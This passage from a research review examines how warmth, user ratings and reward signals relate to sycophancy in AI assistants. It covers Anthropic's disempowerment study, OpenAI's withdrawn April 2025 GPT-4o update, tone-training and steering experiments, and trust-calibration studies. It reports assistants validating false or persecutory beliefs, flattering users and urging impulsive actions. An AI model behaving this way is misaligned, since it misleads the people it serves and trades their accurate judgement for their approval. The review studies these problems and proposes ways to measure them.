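Removing the influence of style from the ranking did not make it a better guide to models' ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for length and language as well. If style merely misled voters, the correlation should have risen. It may have fallen because good models also tend to present their answers well. The votes evidently contain a lot of information about ability, even though voters also respond to style.

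### Thumbs-up ratings and users' judgement

Votes between anonymous models don't show what happens to people who act on the answers. Anthropic's study of real conversations with Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing this. The researchers used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations by their potential for *disempowerment*. A conversation has this potential if it could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant.

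Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The assistant contributed to that risk most often through sycophantic validation, such as confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and rarely through outright fabrication.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds and across different subjects of conversation.

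Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had actually adopted a false belief because of the assistant. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that the assistant had led users to act against their own values. Many of those users expressed regret, for instance after sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Users may therefore rate an assistant poorly for harm they recognise, but highly when it has led them to a false belief they still hold.

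The researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The low ratings after regret are partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the system looked for. The study did not measure the assistant's warmth or check users' decisions against correct answers. It shows that high satisfaction and a risk to judgement can occur together, but it does not show that a warm tone caused either.

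Raw ratings also differ from the reward a developer finally uses. The Anthropic team wrote 360 test conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of the company's standard preference models to pick the best. Picking from more replies did not much change the rate of disempowering ones, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favored such replies, as users appeared to, nor steered away from them.

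### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how much ratings can matter when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

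OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

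OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting results. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

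That trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. The update had also been trained partly on users' ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on these measures. The trial would have needed a measure that flattery could not improve.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about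 a model's behaviour block a launch, even if user trials went well.

The episode is the clearest public case of approval ratings contributing to a sycophantic product, but it doesn't isolate their effect. OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. Memory, for example, may have contributed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

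### Complaints about colder models

Removing a warm model can also bring complaints. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. Some people had become attached to the model. Others said that they needed more time to move their creative work to a new one and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

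OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's choice of personalities when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Besides the default, users could choose friendly, efficient, cynical, nerdy, professional, candid or quirky settings, and they could control how often ChatGPT used emojis (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told users that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs" (quoted in VentureBeat). OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and in January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its release notes.

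Simo said that the model has the same capabilities under every setting. Its answers may still differ in accuracy, since instructing a model to be warm has changed its accuracy in some experiments. The settings also let people who want a plain assistant have one, but people who are most drawn to validation can choose more of it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that they couldn't connect with GPT-5.2 in the same way, partly because of new safeguards that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. But the loudest complaints came from a small group and don't show that most users wanted a warmer assistant.

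### What ratings get right

Users' satisfaction is partly a legitimate measure of an assistant's quality. A pleasant conversation is worth something in itself, and someone who finds an assistant cold may stop reading before the useful part of the answer. Users also know best whether an explanation was too technical, whether a recipe suited the food in their kitchen, and whether they wanted comfort or a plan. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong.

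The evidence on ratings gives this defence considerable support. Truthful answers did better in HH-RLHF, people often preferred agreement when it was deserved, and the French votes tracked models' measured abilities fairly well. In the invented example, too, an answer that is both warm and right gets the highest reward. A developer who ignored ratings would lose much of this information and might produce an assistant that is accurate but hard to use.

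However, the defence is strongest for qualities that users can observe. Straight after a conversation, users can tell whether advice was clear and kind, but often not whether it was correct, and collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve this. A developer can reasonably use satisfaction to choose between two equally accurate assistants, but needs other evidence that they are equally accurate.

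### Measures that could stand beside ratings

Neither OpenAI's trial nor Anthropic's study recorded whether users made better decisions after taking the assistant's advice. A developer could measure this by giving volunteers questions with known answers alongside an ordinary trial of a new model. The table lists four measures and the problem each could reveal even when ratings are high.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Problem it could reveal |
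|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after advice | Compare users' answers before and after the conversation with the correct ones | Users enjoy the help but decide no better, or worse |
| Overreliance and underreliance | Count accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones | A friendly tone makes users accept answers indiscriminately |
| Confidence against correctness | Ask how likely users think they are to be right, then compare with how often they are | Users become surer without becoming more accurate |
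| Inappropriate agreement | Check replies to claims already known to be valid or invalid | The assistant endorses users' mistakes |

The first three measures require human participants because they depend on how users respond. They work best together because overreliance can rise while decisions improve, as in the worked example of 1,000 questions.

Inappropriate agreement is easier to measure because doing so requires no new users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automatic grader that matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 replies. The grader doesn't penalise the assistant for supporting a user who is right, as a simple count of how often it agrees would.

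Personal dilemmas seldom have a known answer, so developers would need a different check for them. They could ask users for a second rating weeks later, when users have seen what came of the advice. Claude users who regretted acting on its suggestions gave low ratings, which indicates that a later rating could reveal some harm that an immediate one would miss. It would not reveal false beliefs that users still hold, so developers would still need the questions with known answers.

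## Ways to keep an assistant warm without raising unearned trust

Developers could remove an assistant's warmth, since models fine-tuned to be cold lost little or no accuracy, but users would lose any benefits of the warmth. Other remedies keep the warmth and change how readily the model agrees, how it expresses doubt, or what help users get when they trust it too much. Researchers have made small models warm without making them more agreeable, though the models usually lost a little accuracy. Remedies aimed at users have worked less consistently, because some change how much advice people accept without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

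### What warmth is good for

Berger and colleagues found that people often reject good advice, so a tone that made them more receptive could help. In the trivia experiment, however, a warm tone seems to have made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, by similar amounts.

There is better evidence that warmth makes correction easier to take. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with imagined disputes, a friendly tone made people trust a critical assistant more but did not detectably change how persuasive its criticism was.

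Warmth may also encourage people to disclose problems. An assistant can't give good advice about mixing medicines with alcohol to someone who is too embarrassed to say how much they drink. This effect is plausible, but none of the tone experiments tested whether people disclose more to a warm assistant than to a neutral one.

Users sometimes want comfort from an assistant. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who first needs reassurance, later wants to understand the problem, and finally benefits from practical guidance. An assistant that started with the guidance might fail this user even if the guidance was accurate.

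Telling a model to be warm can improve some of its answers. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to put emotional connection above everything else, its rate of safe replies to risky requests rose from 77% to 88%, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, rose from 12% to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve on either test.

### Training a model to be warm and still disagree

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation trains models to treat emotional support and endorsement as the same thing. It cites reports of people whose beliefs became more delusional as they talked to a chatbot. Relatives who read the conversations said these people had come to count ordinary supportive language among the evidence that the chatbot agreed with them.

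Training examples can show an assistant supporting a user without endorsing what the user says. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote conversations so that the user was blunt and sceptical while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Four small models trained on these conversations generally refused harmful requests more reliably than models with ordinary warmth training, and they were still warmer than the original models. Rewriting only the users' messages also improved refusals but did not make the models warmer, so the assistant's replies mattered too. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell modestly in all four models. Refusing a harmful request is only one kind of disagreement, and the tests did not measure whether the models would correct a user's factual mistake.

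Shi and colleagues tried matching the tone to the task. They had GPT-4o write new answers for the 4,803 examples from their second experiment. The answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support, which made up 17% of the examples. The table compares models trained on these answers with the original models and with models trained only on warm answers.

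| Measure and training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest under pressure, original | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Honest under pressure, warm throughout | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Honest under pressure, matched tone | 42% | 51% | 62% |
| Not sycophantic, original | 3.7% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Not sycophantic, warm throughout | 3.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Not sycophantic, matched tone | 9.6% | 7.9% | 5.6% |

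Matching the tone avoided much of the loss of honesty, but every model still gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. The matched-tone models also lost about 2 points of accuracy on average across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, compared with half a point for the uniformly warm models, and the Llama model solved 32% of a set of programming problems instead of 43%. In almost every comparison, the matched-tone models scored lower for empathy than the uniformly warm models.

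Reinforcement learning offers more direct control, because developers choose what to reward. Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy, as judged by another model. Its score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. A smaller part of the reward covered general quality, including accuracy, but the judge never compared replies with correct answers. Developers rely on judges like this because, as *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* points out, an emotional conversation has no single right answer to check.

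A factual question has a correct answer even when the person asking it is upset, and Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to questions of this kind. The position of the remark could greatly affect accuracy. The original Llama model's accuracy in medical reasoning fell by 1 point when the remark came first and by 26 points when it came last.

A developer could turn these questions into a reward by checking each answer against an answer key and scoring empathy separately. Adding the two scores could let a very warm but wrong reply outscore a plain, correct one. Giving points for warmth only when the answer is correct would prevent that. Shi and colleagues recommend testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together, but they have not yet done so.

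*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for replies that mirror the user's emotions too closely:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, s − 0.3)

Here, s measures how closely the reply's emotional tone matches that of the user's message, with 1 as a perfect match. A reply with s = 0.8 would lose 0.05 points. The proposal is theoretical, and it penalises emotional resemblance, not agreement. It could therefore miss a cheerful "Great plan!" sent to a user who sounded anxious, and penalise an accurate, suitably sombre reply to bad news.

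### Separate controls for warmth and sycophancy

If a model represented warmth and sycophancy separately, developers could in principle raise its warmth and lower its sycophancy without retraining it. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using steering vectors like those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

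To find the direction for warmth, the researchers had models write 1,000 sets of five replies. The replies in each set ranged from very cold to very warm but gave the same facts and recommendations. In 503 of the sets, the correct reply contradicted something the user believed. A separate model checked the replies and found none, at any level of warmth, that endorsed the mistaken belief.

The directions for warmth and sycophancy turned out to overlap, so moving the model along one also moved it along the other. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore described each internal state x as

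x = r + w·u₁ + s·u₂

where u₁ is the warmth direction, u₂ is the sycophancy direction, w and s are the amounts of each, and r is everything else. They could then change s while holding w fixed. The table shows how often the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer when it had two to choose from.

| Change to the model | Favoured the sycophantic answer | Favoured the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
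| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both changes, overlapping directions | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both changes, separated directions | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but it was already so high that it had little room to rise. Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth. Separating the directions recovered some of it, but the model remained much less warm than at the start, so the two traits seem to be linked in this model in ways that a simple change of coordinates can't undo. The choices don't show whether the model would get more facts right in its own replies.

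Reducing sycophancy may require more than one control. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that, in a model's internal representations, the direction for flattering praise is almost at right angles to the one for agreement, so a developer might remove compliments and leave false agreement untouched. That could make the problem worse if Sun and Wang are right that people find agreement more authentic without compliments. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* also reports that agreeing with a mistake and agreeing with a truth look nearly identical in a model's early layers but differ sharply in its middle ones. A correction applied in the middle layers might therefore reduce false agreement without making the model contradict users who are right.

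A sycophancy control that works for one subject may work poorly for another. In the Llama model tested in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a direction derived from factual questions could change factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, while one derived from opinions changed it by only 11. In a Gemma model, both directions worked about equally well.

Suppressing sycophancy could also make an assistant worse at accepting corrections. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the internal components behind deference to users also help models revise their answers in light of new information. A less deferential model might resist a user's false claim about history but also ignore a correction to its own mistake, so developers would have to test for both.

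### More reliance or better judgement

The training experiments tested models without users, so they can't show whether people's trust became better founded. For remedies aimed at users, a rise in correct decisions isn't enough to show that. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why.

In one study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, or both. The researchers hoped people would accept the advice when the separate verdicts agreed and look more carefully when they conflicted. The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call *appropriate reliance*, rose with each addition.

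| What people saw | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 56% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 64% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 60% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 65% |

People who saw everything made more correct decisions (66.9%, up from 61.8%) because they were considerably more willing to accept advice and most of it was right. They also followed more of the wrong advice, and their ability to tell right advice from wrong barely improved (d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38). With the same acceptance rates, the change would have reduced correct decisions if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

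Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed, so seeing whether they agreed could not help people judge which advice to trust. People still followed the AI more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, and did not change their behaviour when they could see a conflict.

The additions still had value. Always following the AI would have produced 75% correct decisions, more than any group achieved, so these people needed to rely on it more. A warm tone might have had much the same effect. But a remedy for unearned trust has to widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. We can't yet tell whether the answer-checking tool that Liao and Sundar tested does this, because every answer in their experiment was false.

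### Saying when an answer is uncertain

A warm assistant can tell people in its own words that it might be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's" but only 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether expressing uncertainty leads to better decisions. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. People agreed with the system less when it wrote "I'm not sure, but...", and they got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers, though still some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A personal style can therefore be useful when it conveys doubt.

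Hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the assistant hedges mostly when it is wrong, and models do this poorly without prompting. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged on 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedges were therefore only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 where guessing scores 0.5.

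*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) showed that where an AI places its hedges matters a great deal. In the study, 210 people reviewed recordings of a puzzle game in which an AI placed pieces according to a human's instructions. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to judge from the AI's messages whether it had chosen the right piece. When the AI's original messages were shown, these participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones.

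In another version, the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message and hedged only the moves they knew were wrong. People then accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. But an assistant in ordinary use can't identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, people responded to the hedges but did not make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good.

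An interface can also mark doubtful passages. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports an experiment on shopping decisions in which highlighting low-confidence information raised accuracy from 26% to 53% on a question the model tended to get wrong. Highlighting both high- and low-confidence information raised it to 58%. Accuracy on two easier questions was high with or without highlighting, so the marks do not seem to have made people reject good answers. But the effect depends on the form of the marks. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more, not less, when the display showed uncertainty for individual pieces of words.

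Warm writing could make hedges harder to interpret. People say "maybe" and "I think" to be polite as well as to express doubt, so an assistant that softens every statement would hide the few cases where it is unsure. Developers might do better to express warmth through greetings and encouragement, and save tentative wording for doubtful claims. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied warmth and hedging together.

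### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

Warnings on every answer can waste users' time and lose their effect. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed what the assistant offered as each user's trust rose and fell. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 rounds, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

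Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%. Giving the reasons regardless of trust helped less, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance at high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not help.

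Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test on science questions with Llama-3.1-8B and 30 people in each group.

| Rounds with very low or very high trust | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers rejected (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
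| Overreliance and underreliance rates added together | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The last row is the one to compare with the car-price experiment. Error rates that add up to 83.5% mean that people accepted right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. With the adaptive assistant, this gap grew to 31.8 points, so people did not simply follow more advice. Some of the gain may have come from making very cautious people less cautious and very trusting people less trusting, without making anyone better at spotting mistakes. That would still be a real benefit, since both kinds of error fell.

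The method would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot. It needs people to report their trust and learn the correct answer after every question, and that feedback alone can change how much they rely on the assistant. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier rounds instead, their best estimates correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings. They also didn't vary the assistant's tone. If warmth raises trust ratings, an adaptive assistant would offer opposing reasons more often to people who trust it because of its manner, and those people would benefit most from them.

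### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to be kind without being sycophantic. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, says a model should help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. A model may empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but it should not change its own position just to agree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also discourages Claude from fostering forms of dependence that users would not endorse on reflection.

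These policies describe how a model should behave, and the companies mostly test them by examining the model's replies. Their research on users, described earlier, does not show how often people accept an assistant's wrong answers and reject its right ones, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the policies have improved trust calibration.

### A test that would count

A convincing experiment would give people the same right and wrong answers in a warm and a neutral style, and record which answers they acted on. The neutral style would have to be plain enough for people to notice the difference, a weak point in the earlier tone experiments.

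Participants would also need to have something at stake. Researchers could pay them for correct decisions and deduct money for wrong ones, or study decisions the participants have to make anyway, such as how to fill in a tax form. Planting errors in advice about real decisions would be unethical, so there the researchers would have to use the model's own mistakes and have an expert catch them before they did harm.

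The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers in the neutral style, and warmth raises this to 65% without changing how often they accept right ones. By a rough calculation, the experiment would need about 1,600 wrong answers in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assistant were wrong one time in ten, that would mean 16,000 questions per style, or 32 questions for each of 500 people. The real number would be somewhat higher, because some people accept nearly everything and others very little. A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment this size, but it would be a lot for a university laboratory.

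Two more groups would use a warmth-trained model. One would see its answers in their original warm style, and the other would see them rewritten in a neutral style. Comparing the four groups, which match the four columns of the worked example, would show how much of any harm came from the tone and how much from the answers.
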